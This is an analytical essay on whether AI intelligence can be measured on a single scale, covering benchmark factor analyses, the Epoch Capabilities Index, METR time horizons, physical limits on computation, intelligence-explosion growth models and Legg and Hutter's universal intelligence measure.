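Researchers can give hundreds of AI models the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in fields such as mathematics, programming or science. They cannot give horses and octopuses the same tests. Ryan Burnell and colleagues published an early factor analysis of language models in 2023, and David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published a much larger one in 2024. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes both. Later analyses include *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen, Vishne and colleagues, 2025), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026).

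| Analysis | Models with usable scores | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 66% of the variance, and a narrower one |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of the variance |
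| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | A first component with 90% of the variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | A first component with 79% of the variance |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because they depend partly on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component accounts for 60 per cent of the variance in a set of five tests and 55 per cent in a set of ten. The number of factors depends heavily on the rule for deciding which ones are real. Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same shape. His first component explained as much variance as 9.5 of the 12 tests, compared with 1.8 for random data. He kept only that factor, because the second explained as much as 0.9 of a test, compared with 1.6 for random data.

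On these figures the general factor is stronger in AI models than in people, partly because the samples mix models from different years. In a group of children aged four to fourteen, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, newer models are better at nearly everything. Zhu's first factor tracked release dates closely, and removing the effect of the date cut its share of the variance common to the tests from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though with only 96 entries the size of this drop is very uncertain. In Krakauer's data, the same kind of correction cut the first component from 90 to 77 per cent. The general factor remained by far the largest in both cases.

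Krakauer believes that the general factor is now splitting into more than one. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 per cent among those released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The later figure rests on four models, which he concedes is too few to confirm a second factor. He also finds that once he subtracts the general factor from five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of specialisation that general ability had hidden. But his general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must sum to roughly zero. If those remainders vary about equally, their correlations have to average about −0.25, whether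 or not the models specialise. Better evidence of specialisation is that competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions still group together after the subtraction, as do school arithmetic and programming.

To test for extra dimensions, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a single average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The advantage of using three factors reversed with another family of statistical methods, but those methods predicted less accurately overall. One number thus captures most of the differences between current models, and several numbers probably capture a little more.

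None of this establishes that the models have one underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two explanations that would produce much the same correlations. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and the scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers pay for them all.

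Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a hint of the contingent world in its own data. The general component explained about half the variance, and a second, much smaller component was of borderline significance. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at multi-step computer tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. The author does not regard this as strong evidence. The pattern resembles Thomson's argument about people, with the developers' choice of skills to work on in place of overlapping processes.

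### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also turns the general component into a score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain, Atanasov and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. This is the Rasch model with one addition, the slope α, which lets scores rise faster on some benchmarks than on others. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

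Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, but models with scores on several make it possible to link them. Suppose one model has a score on an easy benchmark, another has a score on a hard one, and a third has scores on both. The third model's scores show how much harder the hard benchmark is, so the first two models can go on the same scale even though they share no benchmark. This lets Epoch AI compare models released years apart, even though individual benchmarks soon become too easy to separate the best models.

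Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and sets it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between them. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about one point every 26 days.

An extra ECI point does not always add the same number of percentage points to a benchmark score. In the results Epoch AI lists, a version of GPT-5 nano with an ECI of 138.8 solved 8 per cent of a set of hard problems from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142.0 solved 19 per cent. If the formula holds between these two results, each point multiplies the odds of solving a problem by nearly 1.4. One more point would then lift a model from 50 to 58 per cent, but a model at 95 per cent would gain only about one percentage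 point. This estimate is rough because it uses only two results, and a point changes the odds by different amounts on other benchmarks.

The index alone cannot show that capability is one-dimensional, because the method assigns each model one number whatever the data look like. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. The evidence for it is how well each model's number reproduces its scores on individual benchmarks, and how well the benchmarks agree with one another. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

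That support covers comparisons between AI models. Putting people on the same scale is harder to justify. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many language models have done better on the science questions than on the puzzles, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups.

### Strange intelligence

Researchers often call an uneven capability profile "jagged". *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compared results from more than 80 language models with the usual classification of human abilities. The models' results did not always support grouping skills that belong together in people, such as text reasoning and common-sense reasoning.

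Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, build a general argument on such mismatches in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. The possible goals and environments are countless, and there is no neutral way to divide them up or decide how much each should count. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different number.

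Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence that resembles our own "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence combines superhuman performance at some tasks with mistakes that hardly any person would make, sometimes within a single field. For example, changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make an image classifier mislabel it. Critics have taken such failures as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and would look just as foolish to a being that didn't. If all abilities rose together, one blunder that no person would make would place a system below people. Abilities don't rise together, so the blunder reveals only one weakness. For the same reason, enthusiasts can't infer broad ability from a high IQ score.

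The argument about weights is sound, and it limits what a single score can mean for minds as different as ours and a machine's. It applies most strongly when each mind is better at something important, since a mind that is ahead in everything scores higher under any weighting.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to far exceed people at many things and remain worse at others for as long as machines are built so differently from brains. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they extend, calls such machines "savant systems". The arbitrariness of weights does not support this prediction. The difference in design is a reason to expect machines to have weaknesses in unfamiliar places, but it does not show that developers will be unable to remove those weaknesses.

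### An intelligence explosion without a single scale

Rob Bensinger, writing for MIRI, answered Davis's premise about the speed of progress. He pointed out that Bostrom had labelled his equations as illustrations and was willing to replace the single number with a capability profile. Davis had already allowed for that, so Bensinger also needed to show that the argument works without a single dimension.

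For this he relies on Chalmers's version, in which systems create ever better programmers, and other reasoning abilities rise because they correlate with programming ability. Bensinger suggests that programming could be split further, for example into finding candidate programs and testing them efficiently.

Whether a system that made itself a better programmer would also become a better scientist and negotiator depends on what causes the correlation between skills. In Epoch AI's deep world, it would. In the contingent world it might not, because the correlation came from developers working on every skill at once, and this system would be improving only its programming. It could still use its programming skill to train itself in other fields, but each field would take extra work and suitable data.

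*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to repair Bostrom's equation by treating intelligence as a vector, or list of numbers, and giving each ability its own recalcitrance. The author concedes that Bostrom's chapter would have been stronger with such a model, but still expects fast progress unless the abilities that matter for further improvement run into a bottleneck.

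One slow ability can greatly limit overall progress even while others improve. Suppose half the time in AI research goes into writing code and half into deciding which experiments to run, and a new system does the first part a hundred times faster but the second no faster. A project that took 100 days now takes 50.5. If the system did both parts a hundred times faster, the project would take one day. A single scale doesn't distinguish between these cases, because "a hundred times better" covers every ability. Davis is therefore right that dropping the scale weakens the case for expecting a fast intelligence explosion. Without the scale, a fast explosion depends on the slowest of the necessary abilities, and an average score doesn't show how slow that ability is.

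### Outclassing without a single scale

The case for superintelligence depends less on intelligence being a single scale than the case for an intelligence explosion does. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, cites Davis and agrees that intelligence is not a scalar. It adds that animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, yet people outclass chimpanzees. A machine could outclass people in the same way, with limitations and complications of its own.

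This is the right kind of answer, because it replaces a scale with a comparison of profiles. A profile that is higher than another in every respect ranks above it without any weights, units or total order. Such pairs are rare among near equals but common when the gap is large. In the example with ten tests, the chance that a given person beats another on all ten was 1 in 11. If that person instead comes from a group that averages three standard deviations higher on every test, the chance rises to about 9 in 10. This is why Alexander can rank Tyson above his grandmother but not above Schwarzenegger. The second premise of the objection is therefore too strong, because separate abilities prevent only some pairs of minds from being ranked.

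The calculation assumes a gap of the same size in every ability, but a strange intelligence might be ten standard deviations ahead at one task and two behind at another. Kelly thinks abilities will always be uneven in something like this way. He argues that engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. Machines as a class have surpassed people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

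Trade-offs of this kind hold when resources are fixed. With more resources, a design can improve in every respect, as when a new laptop is lighter, faster and longer-lasting than the one it replaces. Kelly's rule also compares generalists with the best possible specialists, whereas a superintelligence only has to outperform people. Software also avoids part of the problem with combining physical machines. Bolting a crane to a sewing machine makes both worse, but a computer can store a chess program and a translation program and run whichever it needs. It would still have to recognise which program a problem calls for and combine the results, and that may be the hardest part. Kelly's prediction might come true, but his trade-offs do not establish it.

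A superintelligence should not have to outperform humans at everything, because if tasks are divided finely enough, every mind is best at something, such as recalling its own childhood. Alexander notes that people are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way. Bostrom's definition allows for such exceptions by requiring superiority in "virtually all domains of interest". Sotos (2021) illustrates this in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* by plotting a mind as a jagged outline against a circle that represents human performance. His hypothetical superintelligence exceeds human performance in 17 of 20 domains and falls below it in the other three, while his savant exceeds it in only two.

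An outline of that kind needs no overall score, but somebody has to decide which domains are of interest. It also matters which three the machine is worse at. A machine that surpassed people at everything except identifying smells would hardly be held back. If it were instead worse than people at noticing when somebody is lying to it, they might still outwit it, even though it surpassed them at everything else.

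## Speed, strength and height: intelligence as an open-ended quantity

A machine can far outperform people in nearly every domain only if performance in those domains can go far beyond the human level. The most familiar argument that it can compares intelligence to physical traits. People have built machines that lift more, move faster and stand taller than any animal, so presumably they can also build machines that think better than any person.

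### Cranes, dragsters and cheetahs

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, says in an episode of the company's podcast, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit of what is possible. People can't outrun a top-fuel dragster over 100 metres, lift more than a crane or see further than the Hubble telescope, and he expects machines to surpass people in cognition too. He says this has already happened with stored knowledge, since no person has more of it than Google.

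In *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk given in Zagreb in 2016, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski compares intelligence to the speed of a cheetah. Before the industrial age, someone who saw a cheetah might have thought that nothing could go faster. A motorcycle can, but evolution had to produce people before there could be motorcycles. There may likewise be minds much smarter than ours that evolution could not produce directly. Cegłowski, who does not believe in superintelligence, offers the analogy as a premise of Bostrom's argument and spends the rest of the talk attacking that argument. He still accepts that we have no prior reason to place the limit of intelligence near human level, and says that the smartest possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as smart as people.

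The cheetah example refutes the argument that nothing can think better than people because nothing in nature does. It would show that machines will go far beyond people only if intelligence also resembled speed in other ways.

Speed can be measured without reference to animals, so a radar gun that clocks a cheetah at 30 metres per second works equally well on a motorcycle. An IQ is a rank among people, so it can't measure machines in the same way. Cegłowski doubts that intelligence is a quantity anyone can maximise, and suggests that the human level may be a trade-off between things that cannot all increase together.

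With bodies, engineers also know which biological limits don't apply to their machines. A person twice as tall with the same proportions would weigh eight times as much, but their bones would have only four times the cross-section, so each square centimetre of bone would carry twice the load. Steel can carry far more than bone, and a building doesn't have to walk, which is why the tallest building is about 300 times as tall as the tallest man on record. Legg gives a similar account of the brain, which has to fit inside a head and run on food.

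| | Brain | Data centre | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | 1 million |
| Signals per second on one channel | 100 | 10 billion | 100 million |
| Speed of signals | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

These figures measure the resources used for thinking, not its quality. A crane builder can use mechanics to calculate how much more a stronger motor will lift, but no known law predicts how much better a mind would reason with ten million times the power. Davis raises this objection to Bostrom, agreeing that processing speed and memory size are open-ended quantities but saying that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. Legg himself acknowledges that computational complexity may keep a superintelligence from being much better than people at some things.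 For example, a computer that tries passwords a million times faster can break passwords only about four letters longer in the same time.

### How far off the physical limits are

Even speed has a limit, because nothing travels faster than light, but that limit is far above a cheetah's speed. The fastest car has gone about 11 times as fast as a cheetah, and the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that falls close to the Sun, has gone about 6,400 times as fast. Light is more than 1,500 times as fast as the probe.

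Davis says Bostrom thinks intelligence is limited only by the finite size of the universe and similar considerations, but Bensinger, in his reply for MIRI, points out that Bostrom says intelligence cannot be infinite. The important question is how far away the limit is.

Physicists have worked out limits for computation. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

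minimum heat per erased bit = kT × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine running on the brain's 20 watts could erase up to about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A common rough estimate is that the brain's synapses, the junctions between its neurons, pass on 10¹⁵ signals a second. If so, each signal uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, nearly seven million times Landauer's minimum. This comparison may overstate the potential advantage of machines, because one signal could be equivalent to many bit erasures. It may also understate that advantage, because a computer that never erased anything would not be subject to Landauer's minimum.

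In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a much higher limit, which depends only on energy. A one-kilogram computer that converted all its mass into energy for computing could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. It would be as hot as a nuclear explosion, so nobody will build one, but the calculation shows that physical limits on computing speed would not be the reason if people are close to the limit of intelligence.

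The speed of light also limits how large a mind can be if it has to work as a unit. A signal moving at 30 metres per second takes about 5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. A signal moving at the speed of light would cross a data centre 300 metres wide in a microsecond, a 5,000th of the time. But it would take nearly half a second, about 90 times as long as the brain signal, to cross a computer as wide as Jupiter, like the one at the right-hand end of Yudkowsky's line. Such a computer could have an enormous number of fast parts, but they would have to work mostly on their own. Legg's advantages in size and signal speed therefore can't simply be multiplied together.

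These are all limits on computing. A problem can also impose limits, for example when nobody can collect enough information to predict the outcome. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* examines limits on prediction and concludes that they are real but leave room for AI to improve substantially on human intelligence.

### Thinking a million times faster

Bostrom calls a system that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster, a speed superintelligence. This is the easiest kind to imagine, because it needs no thoughts that a person couldn't have. It also makes the comparison with vehicles literal, because thinking has a speed. In a footnote that MIRI quotes, Bostrom argues that a speed-up of at least a million times is physically possible. Signals could travel more than a million times faster than they do in nerves, transistors already switch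 more than a million times faster than neurons fire, and synapses give off more than a million times the minimum heat that physics requires.

If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* makes a more cautious estimate. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. If matching a single firing takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, then a billion operations a second equal a million firings a second, which is still 10,000 times faster than a neuron.

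Neither figure measures thinking. Today's AI systems already run on fast transistors. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Much of this speed-up comes from taking fewer steps, for instance by writing a program in one go. It is far below 10,000-fold, but the physical argument is about what is possible rather than what today's programs achieve.

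Davis objects that "all that running faster does is to save you time". If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do whatever B can do by taking ten times as long. Bensinger replies that saving time is exactly the ability Bostrom is worried about. He imagines a community of AI scientists who are no better than human scientists except that they think a million times faster. In one hour they get through a million hours of thought:

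1,000,000 hours ÷ 8,766 hours in a year ≈ 114 years

Bensinger rounds this to 115 years of thinking in an hour. In a day they would think for about 2,700 years, and in three months for 250,000. These years include no sleep, so a person who works 2,000 hours a year would need five centuries to match one hour of their thinking. He compares the advantage to sending someone a thousand years into the past with all of today's knowledge and technology.

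Davis is right that speed doesn't enlarge the set of problems a machine could eventually solve, but many problems have deadlines. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes two days to compute, however accurate it is. Being slower than a rival is also a disadvantage in a competition. Davis's objection has more force against the hope that speed will make up for a missing ability, since a very fast mouse would still not learn algebra. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem by starting with a mind that can already do what people can.

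Experiments reduce the figure of 114 years far more than Davis's objection does. Suppose scientists now spend a share w of their time waiting for results and the rest thinking, and a machine speeds up only the thinking by a million times. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w) / 1,000,000)

| Share of time now spent waiting | Progress in one hour |
|---|---|
| None | 114 years |
| One part in a million | 57 years |
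| 0.1 per cent | 6 weeks |
| 1 per cent | 4 days |
| 10 per cent | 10 hours |
| 50 per cent | 2 hours |

If waiting takes up one per cent of a project's time, faster thinking can make the project at most a hundred times faster. Bensinger accepts the general point, and says that if a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, the resources to build it may matter more than the speed of thought.

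The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that faster thinkers would run the same experiments. They would have about 2,700 years to think during each day-long experiment, so they could choose the next one carefully and learn more from its result. They could also run many at once, or replace some with calculations.

### Growth with and without a ceiling

The same assumption about how far intelligence can rise determines what Bostrom's equation predicts. In the equation, the growth rate of intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Let I stand for intelligence in some unit, starting at 1, and suppose the system does all its own design work, so that optimization power equals I. The outcome then depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

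| Recalcitrance | Growth per year | Intelligence after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | I | 22,026 |
| Equals I | 1 | 11 |
| Equals I² | 1 / I | 4.6 |

In the first row, every gain speeds up the next one, and growth is exponential. In the second row, a better designer faces a proportionally harder problem, and the two effects cancel. In the third row, progress keeps slowing but never stops. Intelligence has no ceiling in any of the three rows, so the lack of a ceiling does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam has argued against an explosion since 2014 on the grounds that a smarter mind is harder to design, perhaps so much harder that each machine adds a smaller gain than the one before. The second row is a mild version of his counter-model, in which reaching twice the intelligence takes about four times the total work.

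Some assumptions give even faster growth than the first row. One of Bostrom's illustrative curves reaches infinity after 18 months. In the passage MIRI quotes, he says recalcitrance would stop being constant as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner".

We now have some evidence about which row is closest to the truth. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Luisa Rodriguez describes an 11-week METR investigation at the AI company Anthropic. METR's best guess was that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing research accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic removed much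 of the supporting evidence from the public version. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If METR is right, recalcitrance has not yet risen fast enough to cancel the contribution of better AI.

Even a clear answer about the past year would say little about a ceiling further up. The standard equation for growth towards a ceiling K is the logistic equation:

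growth per year = I × (1 − I / K)

When I is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As I approaches K, the bracket falls to zero and growth stops. Starting from 1, intelligence after t years is

I = K / (1 + (K − 1) × e^(−t))

| Years | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
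| 3 | 6.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 129 | 148 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 957 | 22,026 |

After half a year, the results under the two ceilings differ by only 6 per cent, too little for most measurements of AI to detect, even though one ceiling is a hundred times higher than the other. After three years the lower ceiling is obvious, but the higher one has reduced the result by only 2 per cent compared with no ceiling. A long run of exponential growth is therefore evidence against a ceiling just above the present level, but almost no evidence about one a thousand times higher. Growth can also slow quickly. A system at a tenth of its ceiling has lost only a tenth of its original growth rate, and about three doubling times later it has lost half.

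### METR's time horizon

The growth equations need a unit of intelligence. METR's measure, the time horizon, avoids an invented unit by using hours of human work.

METR first pays skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

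Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function that Epoch AI also uses in its index. When t equals h, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon. This is again the Rasch model with a slope, using the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and the AI's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, it always succeeded on a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

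The time-horizon scale has no built-in maximum. An IQ of 10,000 is meaningless, but a horizon of 10,000 hours would mean that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five working years.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time-horizon estimates. The horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. It reached 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

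The highest readings are unreliable because METR is running out of hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the set contains few very long tasks and that METR has often had to guess how long they take people. She works at METR and does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The result still impressed her enough that she called her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year much too conservative.

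The estimates also depend on the method. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, although the models were the same. In March, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent. METR also thinks that errors in the human times may have inflated the horizons of the best models. Correcting for them might lower those horizons by about 30 per cent, but the correction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

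In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for people's failed attempts shifts horizons the other way, by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect it. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. The trend is therefore much better established than any single horizon estimate. But a ceiling at ten times the present horizon would so far have slowed growth by only about a tenth, which could easily go undetected in METR's data. METR has seen no slowdown, but notes that when a logistic curve is fitted to the early part alone,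 small changes in the data can give wildly different ceilings.

The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty at different points on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Although hours are a ratio scale for task length, a horizon ten times longer doesn't necessarily mean ten times the ability.

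Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that such tasks reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. He cites METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real jobs. For example, none involves working with or against others, and very few allow a single mistake to do much damage. METR expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

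METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addresses some of this. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR's staff considered none of the new AI tests that the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

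Records from inside AI companies suggest that AI can handle only shorter tasks in ordinary work than METR's figures imply. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The gap looks smaller at 50 per cent success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. That suggests the agents succeed half the time on research tasks of around two hours, compared with at least 16 hours on METR's tasks.

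Part of this gap may come from the unit. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might finish the same task up to ten times faster. An hour of an OpenAI researcher's time could therefore represent a much harder task than an hour on METR's scale. A radar gun doesn't have this problem, because a metre is the same length whoever is running. Human hours can measure a task that takes a person fifty years, but they stop working at the point that matters most for superintelligence, where no person could ever finish the task.

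## Best possible performance in games and in theory

Success, unlike speed or height, has a maximum by definition. Nobody can win more than all of their games or get more than all of the answers right. If intelligence is a kind of success, it has a maximum too, and the case for superintelligence depends on how far below that maximum people are. We know this distance exactly in a few games.

### Perfect play

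Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, and children soon learn how to avoid losing. If neither player makes a mistake, the game is a draw. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a world that consists only of this game. Nobody there could act more intelligently than a player who never loses, so even unlimited computing speed would not lead to an intelligence explosion.

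This is right if the opponent never makes a mistake either, but some perfect players do better than others against weaker opponents. Opening in a corner leaves the opponent one safe reply, the centre, while opening in the centre leaves four, the corners. Neither opening can lose if the player continues correctly, but against someone who replies at random, the corner leads to a winning position seven times in eight and the centre four. So even in noughts and crosses, a player who understands the opponent can gain something that perfect play does not guarantee.

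Chess has a perfect strategy as well. To find it, a computer would start with the positions where the game is over, mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move, and then work backwards. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and it is lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. Any position left unmarked is a draw. Computers have done this for all chess positions with up to seven pieces, and have found forced wins that take more than 500 moves. Researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play in draughts leads to a draw.

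Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions, far too many for any existing computer to examine. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player, since Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions.

He then supposes that the whole world consists of chess. The perfect program has an intelligence of 1, and the best program at time t has an intelligence of t, so intelligence rises steadily to 1 and stops. Rescaling can remove this ceiling, as it does for percentages, because 1 / (1 − I) goes to infinity as intelligence I approaches 1. But Hutter doubts that the result would be a real explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at t + 0.001 seems only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at t. This is only an intuition, and it would be hard to defend if the program at 0.999 beat the one at 0.998 in every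 game.

Hutter also reasons that minds at the maximum could differ only in their speed and in the information they had. If people were not far below the maximum, they could understand a society of extremely fast minds by recording it and playing the recording in slow motion. He thinks people are probably too far below the maximum for this to work.

### A score for every possible agent

The real world is much richer than chess, and Hutter says that intelligence in it may have no upper limit. But he also has a measure on which it does have one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

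Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions in response to what it has seen so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which sends the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
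- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A row of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it, while the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a very high one.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. It halves with every extra bit of complexity, so a simple environment counts for much more than a complicated one. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complicated environment and is useless in nearly all the others.

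The total cannot exceed 1, because no environment gives a reward of more than 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. The weights have this limit because they can be treated as the chances of producing programs by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular program of n bits is 2^(−n). The formula uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, so the same series of tosses can't produce two programs, and their chances can't add up to more than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, add that no agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because some environments give the full reward whatever the agent does and others never give any.

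The same weights appear in Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose somebody sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and has to predict the next one. The rule "add two" gives 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. Solomonoff induction considers every program whose output matches the numbers so far, gives a program of n bits the weight 2^(−n), and predicts with the weighted average. If "add two" took 20 bits and the longer formula took 60, "add two" would get about a trillion times as much weight.

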